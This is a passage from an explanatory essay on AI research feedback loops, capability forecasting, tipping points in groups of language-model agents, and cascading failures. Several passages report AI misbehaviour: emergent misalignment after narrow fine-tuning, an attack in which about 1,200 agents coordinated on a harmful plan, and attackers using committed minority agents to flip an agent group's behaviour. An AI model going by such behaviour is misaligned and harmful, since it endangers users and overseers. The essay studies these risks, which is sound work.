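| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 0.70 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. The last two rows are probably more relevant to the loop, since AI can help with every stage, but they differ by a factor of almost two.

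Eth and Davidson concluded from the evidence they had that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that r is below 1, because even at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 78 per cent more work than the last.

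### Limits on computing power and experiments

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and testing AI training methods takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the number of chips stays fixed, extra researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

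Suppose this bottleneck means that doubling software efficiency speeds up research by only 50 per cent. At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last, so it takes 1.78 ÷ 1.5 = 1.19 times as long. The bottleneck has lowered the effective value of r from 1.2 to about 0.8, so the loop slows down instead of accelerating.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. They also think developers could find ways around the months it takes to train a model from scratch. Their argument about chips requires efficiency gains to extend to the most important experiments, including large ones. Studies have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

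AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total use falls to 50.5 per cent of its original level, so overall efficiency almost doubles, and further improvement in that stage can't raise it past double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Cunningham and Shetty (2026) make a similar argument in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, where they compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The harvest jumps when the robot arrives, but someone still has to pick the apples on the higher branches.

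METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested six of them on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. The AI models started from a version that people had already heavily optimised, and they made only small contributions. This fits the apple-picking model, but the test may understate what AI could do on a fresh problem because it started after people had found the easy gains.

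Better models earn more revenue, which can loosen these limits by paying for more chips for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues show that adding such economic loops to the research loop can sustain an acceleration that the research loop could not sustain alone, though they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so to determine whether acceleration would be self-sustaining today, an analyst needs to know both r and how much a better model increases research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues measure model quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is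 9 per cent. Compounded over ten points, that gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required.

By this estimate the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. The 9 per cent figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are weak evidence. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

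The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without help, OpenAI's models finished 86 per cent of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80 per cent on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's programming tasks, a leading model had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about three hours. Naam also points to a chart in which Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

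These figures show that AI still needs people, but a model that needs help every 15 minutes can save its user a lot of time. The figures are therefore better evidence against full automation in the near future than against faster research.

The companies' other measures look more dramatic, but most of them measure activity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents, which measures use rather than benefit, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart discussed by the programmer Willison (2026).

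Surveys have a similar problem. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use the saved time for less important tasks, and METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its later experiments with programmers suggested a speed-up, but METR (2026) warned that the results were unreliable because some developers and tasks had dropped out of the sample, possibly those that AI helped most.

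### Has the pace doubled?

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress in a September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7 times.

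On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the trend had not changed.

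The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives two more reasons the estimate might be too high: the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

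METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. On the simplest reading, progress is running at twice its old pace, and without AI it would be running at about 1.2 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff said that AI helped mostly as an assistant, which fits Naam's evidence on autonomy. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

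Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would help other developers speed up. Even so, METR's report is the best evidence so far that the loop affects the pace of progress at a leading company, and it weakens Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of acceleration.

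AI can speed up research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research twice as fast and the gain then stopped growing, models would improve at twice the old rate indefinitely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two cases with a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

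The second possibility makes an observed speed-up hard to use as a warning. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

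### Extrapolating the curve

Forecasters can also extend a trend without modeling its mechanism. METR's best-known trend tracks the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for the horizon, which differ only in the period used to fit the curve. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from five hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, at each rate.

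| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 5 hours to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 1.8 years |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

In March METR corrected an error that had inflated the time horizons of recent models. The correction cut some horizons by 20 per cent, which is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate, so it matters much less than the choice of period. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, which implies roughly 11-fold growth a year.

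The faster trend since 2024 may not result from the research loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can raise the pace once without making the next technique easier to find.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that the pace would keep rising. In one version of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. The one-parameter model gives the same curve at r = 1.18.

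In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal objected that the data gave little support for this curve and that its shape largely determined the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings together fit into 40 months, wherever the curve starts. The forecast therefore depends very little on what models can do today. A model with a one-hour horizon reaches a month of work in about 22 months, and a model with a 15-second horizon, 240 times shorter, needs only 10 months more. With steady four-month doublings, the difference would be 32 months.

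Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepted some corrections in his reply but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that people can work on a project for as long as it takes, so AI that matched them at everything would have no upper limit on its time horizon. A curve with steady doublings would never reach that point. This is a good argument that the curve must steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10 per cent is the right rate.

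*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Naam says that it implied an 80 per cent success rate on 11-hour tasks by July 2026, 44 times OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes. But the forecast concerned benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real research. Naam's own extrapolation from the Epoch index gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, and 11 hours for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. By that measure, the forecast for July was about one and a half doublings too high, and models reached the predicted level only a few months late.

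The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again after METR's November report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the revision goes too far. Unlike the group, he puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also warns that small changes in the assumed acceleration can greatly shift the predicted date.

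## Thresholds and tipping points

A reinforcing loop can stay weak for years and then become dominant once some quantity passes a critical value. Writers on AI risk call such values thresholds or tipping points, often without distinguishing between them. A sudden jump on a graph can have several explanations, and each calls for a different response.

### Explaining a sudden jump

The simplest explanation for a threshold is a trigger, a rule that fires at a set value. For example, a speed camera might flash only at cars going faster than 60 miles an hour. AI companies write triggers into their safety policies when they promise extra safeguards for any model that reaches a certain level of ability. Because somebody chose the value, an analyst can look it up and the rule's owner can change it.

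A tipping point is a property of a system, not a level that someone chooses. A canoe, for example, rights itself after a small lean, but past a certain angle it capsizes and stays upside down even if the paddler leans back.

The way an effect is measured can also create a threshold. A student who learns a little every week may see their marks rise steadily, but the exam result changes from fail to pass all at once.

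An analyst can often tell these cases apart by reversing the cause and by measuring the effect more finely.

| Explanation | Example | If the cause goes back to its old value | If someone measures more finely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Speed camera | The effect stops | The jump remains |
| Tipping point | Capsized canoe | The effect persists | The jump remains |
| Measurement | Exam pass mark | The result switches back | The jump becomes a gradual change |

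Reversing the cause is often impossible with AI. For example, nobody can withdraw chatbots from an entire economy to see whether it returns to its earlier state. Most claims about tipping points in society therefore rely on models, laboratory experiments or comparisons with other fields.

### Two stable states and hysteresis

A standard equation for a system that can tip is

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and a is the outside pressure on it. For example, x could describe how AI companies treat outside safety tests, and a could be pressure from investors who want faster releases. When x is near −1, nearly all companies commission tests before they release a model, and when it is near 1, nearly all skip them. The term x represents a reinforcing loop. The more companies skip tests, the more their rivals lose by waiting, and the more companies test, the worse a rival looks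 if it doesn't. The term −x³ is a balancing effect that keeps x from growing forever.

With no outside pressure (a = 0), x can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable, because a system that starts just below 0 moves to −1 and one that starts just above 0 moves to 1.

As the pressure a rises, the lower stable state moves up and the unstable state moves down until they meet. In any resting state, a = x³ − x. For negative x, this expression peaks at x = −1/√3 (about −0.58), where it equals 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Once a exceeds this value, the lower state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper state at about 1.15.

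Before the jump, raising a from 0 to 0.3 moves x only from −1 to −0.79. Raising a from 0.38 to 0.39 then moves x from −0.63 to 1.16. A forecaster extrapolating linearly from the first change would have predicted a rise of less than 0.01 for the second.

Lowering the pressure to 0.38 again does not undo the jump, because the upper state still exists there. It exists even at a = 0, where x settles at 1. The upper state vanishes only when a drops below −0.385, and x then falls to about −1.15. The gap between the values of a at which the two jumps occur is called hysteresis. In the example, most companies would go on skipping tests after the investors' pressure had disappeared, and restoring the old practice would take strong pressure in the opposite direction, perhaps from regulators or insurers. Hysteresis also means that the current pressure is not enough to forecast the system's behavior,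 because at a = 0 the system could be in either stable state, depending on its past.

A shock can tip the system earlier by pushing x past the unstable state. The push needed is 1 at a = 0, 0.45 at a = 0.3, and 0.11 at a = 0.38. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a catastrophe of this form, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The equation shows that this idea is coherent, since the push needed to tip a system can shrink by nine-tenths while the system's state changes much less. But it can't show that society has two stable states of this kind. Kasirzadeh argues for the possibility but doesn't locate a threshold.

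### A riot that depends on one person

The cubic equation treats a whole industry as a single quantity. Differences between individuals can also decide whether a group tips. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

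If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, somebody still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and blame a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

In general, let r be the share of the crowd that is rioting and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. The share rioting at the next moment is F(r). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, because everybody willing to join a riot of that size has already joined.

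The jump does not require such an artificial list of thresholds. Granovetter also found it in a crowd whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then leapt to nearly all 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. The slightly wider curve contains a few more people with very low thresholds, enough to keep the riot spreading.

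The original crowd of 100 is unusually fragile. If people gather at random from a city with the same even spread of thresholds, about half of all crowds produce at most one rioter, because they have nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which friends had more influence than strangers, the most common outcome was usually a single rioter.

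Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the group more predictable, because chance can make up for a missing threshold. In the crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1, someone with a threshold of 2 might join early on impulse, and the riot would continue. The result that a small change in thresholds can stop a riot therefore depends on people following their thresholds exactly.

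Granovetter meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made it, such as joining a strike or adopting a new technology. It would also cover AI companies deciding whether to skip a safety test after their competitors have. To tell whether one company's decision would lead the rest to skip the test, an analyst needs to know how many companies would skip it first and how many would follow one or two others, not just the companies' average willingness.

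### Tipping a group of AI agents

Researchers can measure this kind of threshold directly in groups of AI agents by rerunning the same group with one thing changed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), copies of a language model played a naming game. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its own last few rounds, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 nevertheless settled on a shared name.

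The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two names, added agents that always gave the other name, and looked for the smallest number of these agents that could convert everyone else. In the table, the "stronger" name is the one that groups favoured when they started with no history.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn the weaker name | Needed to overturn the stronger name |
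|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | None | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In a similar experiment with people, Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention. The threshold evidently varies among AI agents. The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without outside pressure, while the Llama 2 agents needed a committed majority to give up the stronger one.

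Groups of the other three models kept either name indefinitely when left alone. If a committed minority converted such a group, the new name should therefore persist even after the minority left, which would be hysteresis. An experimenter could test this by removing the minority after the group switched names.

The percentages are rough because most come from ten runs, and those for Llama 3 from only three. The researchers also gave each group a limited time to switch (30 rounds for most models), so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

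Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might be reproducing experiments they had read about in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that every model they asked answered that it was playing against one opponent, not a population. They also argued that agents repeating memorised results would keep using the agreed name and ignore a committed minority. This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that agents would switch as readily when they had real work to do and reasons to prefer one option.

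*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports an independent test with mixed results. The test used groups of 24 agents running on smaller, openly available models, with committed minorities of 10 to 40 per cent. Nine of the models formed conventions and went through the tipping test. Minorities of 20 to 40 per cent overturned the convention in seven of them, but even a 40 per cent minority failed to do so in the other two. Two further models never formed a convention in the standard set-up.

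Bin Tareaf also found that trivial changes could have large effects. One model formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when the instructions described each agent in a sentence, but in none when they gave the same description as a table. Tipping among AI agents thus seems real but sensitive to details that would vary between products, so a critical fraction measured in one experiment is a poor forecast for another system.

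Further work by the original group gives more reason for caution about any single figure for the critical fraction. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the fraction changed with the size of the group before levelling off in large ones. With one model, a 3 per cent minority was enough to replace one word with another, but switching back took more than 63 per cent. These large-group figures come from a mathematical model that the researchers checked against simulations.

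Flint and colleagues also found that when a group will not move directly from word A to word B, an attacker may be able to use a minority to move it to word C and from there to B. Fewer than 10 per cent of the routes through one intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents required, but a defender who tested only the direct switch would miss them. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that minorities placed at well-connected points in the network of contacts could be much smaller and still succeed.

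Real groups of AI agents have coordinated on things nobody asked them to do. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Passaro and colleagues. The attack shows that agents can converge on a harmful plan, but it does not show that a committed minority caused them to do so.

Thresholds in groups are sometimes predictable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments with people by Andreoni and colleagues (2021), in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point. A company that runs many AI agents could try to estimate their threshold before release by introducing agents committed to a different behaviour and measuring how many it takes to change the group's behaviour.

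### Sudden gains in capability

Much of the debate about thresholds in AI concerns individual models that appear to gain an ability all at once. Kolt and colleagues compare such gains to phase transitions, like water freezing at a certain temperature. As developers use more computing power and data, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its ability to do a particular task can seem to emerge suddenly.

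The idea became popular after Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores rose sharply.

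In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a problem has a ten-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily, its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently, it solves 0.1 per cent of the problems. At 80 per cent per digit it solves 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent.

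When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic looked much smoother. They also found that over 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which gave no partial credit. By scoring image models with similarly strict rules, they artificially produced "emergent" jumps in ability that had not appeared before.

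All-or-nothing scoring explains many sudden jumps in measured performance, but the jumps can still be dangerous because some real tasks also require complete success. Attack code with ten essential steps fails if one step is wrong, so the attacker sees the same sudden change as a marker who gives no partial credit. This explanation makes the change easier to forecast, because an analyst can measure the success rate of each step in weaker models and extend that trend.

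Better scoring does not remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with a smoother measure of success, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value. A jump between two published models is weaker evidence of a threshold. Kolt and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had solved 2 per cent. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, found that the released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent. The two tests may have differed in the version of the model, the computing power and the choice of problems, so some of the original jump could reflect test conditions.

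Experiments that follow one model through training give a clearer view. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to solve new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned modular arithmetic, which works like arithmetic on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours. They found that the network had gradually built a general method while its score on new problems stayed low, and that the score jumped as it discarded its memorised answers. A suitable measurement would therefore have shown progress before the jump, but the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already worked out the network's method.

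Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, suggested another source of jumps. At each size, they trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, some models learned the skill and others did not, and the share that learned it changed gradually with size. Suppose 40 per cent of small models and 60 per cent of larger ones learn a skill. The median model goes from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. A developer who trains only one model of each size could easily mistake a chance difference between training runs for a threshold.

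Harmful behaviour can appear abruptly in AI models. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found that an abrupt change inside models during this training corresponded to an abrupt change in their behaviour. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore an affected model. Although the change is sudden, it does not look like a tipping point with strong hysteresis, because it is so easy to undo.

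Forecasters have had some success in predicting when an ability will appear. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that this made the jump in performance appear at a smaller size. Extrapolating from these results, they could predict in some cases whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used for training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, predicting an ability at four times the current computing power gives about a year of warning.

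### Warning signs before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings that work even when the threshold is unknown. Their main idea is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. In the equation dx/dt = a + x − x³, a small disturbance around a stable state shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1. The rate is 2 at x = −1 and falls to zero at x = −0.58, where the lower stable state disappears.

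Slower recovery also shows in the system's fluctuations. If small random shocks keep arriving, the system has not recovered from one before the next arrives, so its fluctuations grow larger (higher variance). Each reading also becomes more similar to the one before it (higher autocorrelation). The table shows approximate values for the lower state, assuming small shocks of constant strength.

| Pressure (a) | Time to recover halfway | Variance compared with a = 0 | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
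|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Laboratory experiments support the theory. Yeast cells help one another break down sugar, so a colony that becomes too sparse dies out. Lei Dai and colleagues found in 2012 that fluctuations in yeast colonies grew larger and lasted longer as heavier dilution brought the colonies closer to collapse. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added predatory fish to a lake in Michigan and reported in 2011 that warning signals were visible more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues examined records of eight ancient abrupt climate shifts and found rising autocorrelation before all of them.

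The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out a flaw in this last kind of evidence. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), they simulated systems that occasionally jumped to another state by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they selected only the runs that had jumped, they often found warning signals. Researchers who look back at famous collapses make the same selection, so they can find patterns with no predictive value.

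Even a fairly good warning signal can mislead when few systems are approaching a tipping point. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 systems are approaching one, and the signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. It then gives 40 correct warnings and 190 false alarms, so only about one warning in six is correct. Boettiger and Hastings also showed in simulations that common indicators may not reliably distinguish a deteriorating system from a stable one, especially when the record is short.

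Other collapses happen without a warning signal. A large shock can push a system past its unstable state while it still recovers quickly from small disturbances, and when the cause changes fast, there is too little time to collect the data needed to detect a signal. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no warning signals before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings.

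Even a genuine signal is a poor guide to when a tipping point will occur. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used such signals to estimate that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse around the middle of this century. The next year, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with different data and assumptions and got dates between 2050 and 8065.

A few studies have looked for comparable signals in AI training. Pascal Notsawo and colleagues reported in 2023 that certain oscillations early in training could help predict whether a network would later grok. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch studied emergent misalignment in 2025 and found that the models' behaviour changed after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in the model's parameters. A developer might use such a peak as a warning, but would first need to measure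 how often one occurs without any change in behaviour.

The ecologists' method would be harder to apply to AI in society because it requires a long series of comparable readings from a system that changes slowly, and companies replace their models every few months. Each new model can change both the average behaviour and the size of the fluctuations for reasons unrelated to a tipping point.

Groups of agents are a more promising place to start, because an experimenter can disturb them repeatedly and time their recovery. Flint Ashery and colleagues' results suggest that an operator would have to compare each group with its own past, because a group that fluctuates more than another is not necessarily closer to tipping. Their Llama 3.1 agents strayed from the stronger name fairly often when left alone, yet it took a minority of 42 per cent to overturn that name. The Llama 3 agents hardly strayed,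 and a minority of 12.5 per cent was enough.

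## Cascades through connected systems

In the tipping experiments, AI agents changed their behaviour in response to one another. Systems can also fail together because they all respond the same way to something outside the group. A log of what failed and when may look the same in both cases.

Many systems can fail together in three main ways. In an overload, one failure puts extra strain on the remaining systems. When a power line fails, for example, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overheat and fail too. In imitation, behaviour passes from one member of a group to the next, as when savers see a queue outside a bank and join it. Both are cascades. The third way is a common cause, where the systems fail without affecting one another. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and each would have crashed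 even if no other computer had received the update.

### When a failure can spread

In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts worked out when one failure can spread through a large network. Each member has a threshold, like the rioters in Granovetter's model, but Watts defined it as a fraction of the member's neighbours. The members can be people who pass on a rumour or machines that break down, so the model covers both imitation and overload.

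Suppose that a system fails once a fifth of its neighbours have failed. If it has five neighbours or fewer, one failure is enough to bring it down, and Watts calls such a system vulnerable. If it has six, it takes two. Early in a cascade, failures are so sparse that two of them seldom reach the same system, so the cascade has to travel through vulnerable systems. Watts showed that it can become large if

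Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of systems with k neighbours, ρₖ is the share of those that are vulnerable, z is the average number of neighbours, and the sum is over all k. Dividing the left-hand side by z gives the number of further failures that each early failure causes. This number must be more than 1 for a cascade to spread, as with the reproduction number of an epidemic. The factor k − 1 appears because a failure that reaches a system through one link can spread through its other links. The table applies the formula to a network with random links.

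| Average number of neighbours | Further failures per early failure | Can a large cascade start? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.34 | No |

Large cascades are possible when the average number of links per system is between about 1 and 5.8. Failures cannot spread far if there are very few links, and if there are many, each system has so many working neighbours that one failure makes little difference. Near the upper end of the range, Watts found that most failures die out at once but a rare one spreads to nearly the whole network. That rare failure may look no different from the others, so a long record of small incidents is poor evidence that a large one is impossible.

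Watts started each cascade with a very small shock. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense connections absorb small shocks but spread large ones. To see why, imagine ten banks, each with $10 million of spare capital. One bank collapses and passes a loss to the banks that lent to it. Any bank that loses more than its spare capital also collapses and passes the rest of the loss to its own lenders.

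| How the banks lend | Further collapses after a $55 million loss | Further collapses after a $120 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to all the others | 0 | 9 |
| Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | 5 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully connected inside | 4 | 4 |

When every bank lends to all the others, each of the nine remaining banks loses $6.1 million in the small shock and survives. In the large shock each loses $13.3 million, and they all collapse. The change is abrupt, since all nine survive a loss of $90 million but collapse at $91 million. If the banks are split into two groups, four of the nine fail in either case, but the other five always survive. A regulator therefore needs to know how large the shocks will be to judge whether more connections would make the banks safer.

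The same arithmetic applies to companies that sell access to AI models. Suppose ten of them each handle 100 requests a second and have room for 15 more. If one goes down and its customers switch to the other nine, each of those receives about 11 extra requests a second, which it can handle. If two go down at once, each of the other eight receives 25 extra requests a second and is overloaded. A common cause that disables two companies can therefore start a cascade even when a single outage would not.

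Networks can also depend on each other. During the Italian blackout of September 2003, power stations shut down and cut electricity to parts of the communications network that helped control the grid, which led to further shutdowns. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled this kind of loop in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010). They paired every node in one network with a node in another. In their model, a node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

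If each node has four neighbours on average and 38 per cent of the power stations fail at random, failures spread back and forth between the two networks and then stop, leaving about 37 per cent of stations working. If 39 per cent fail, the failures continue until almost no stations are working. A power network that did not depend on the other network would still have 54 per cent of its stations connected after losing 39 per cent, and would break up gradually as losses approached 75 per cent.

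These results depend heavily on the assumption that a node fails as soon as its partner does. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues compared this kind of model with more detailed simulations of power grids. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the grid and its communications made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to contain a failure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that the structure of a systemic failure depends on its domain, and that the way a financial system collapses probably has no counterpart elsewhere. The study uses imagined scenarios, including one about AI agents in an electricity grid, so it can help identify connections to examine but cannot measure their strength.

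### Many firms, one model

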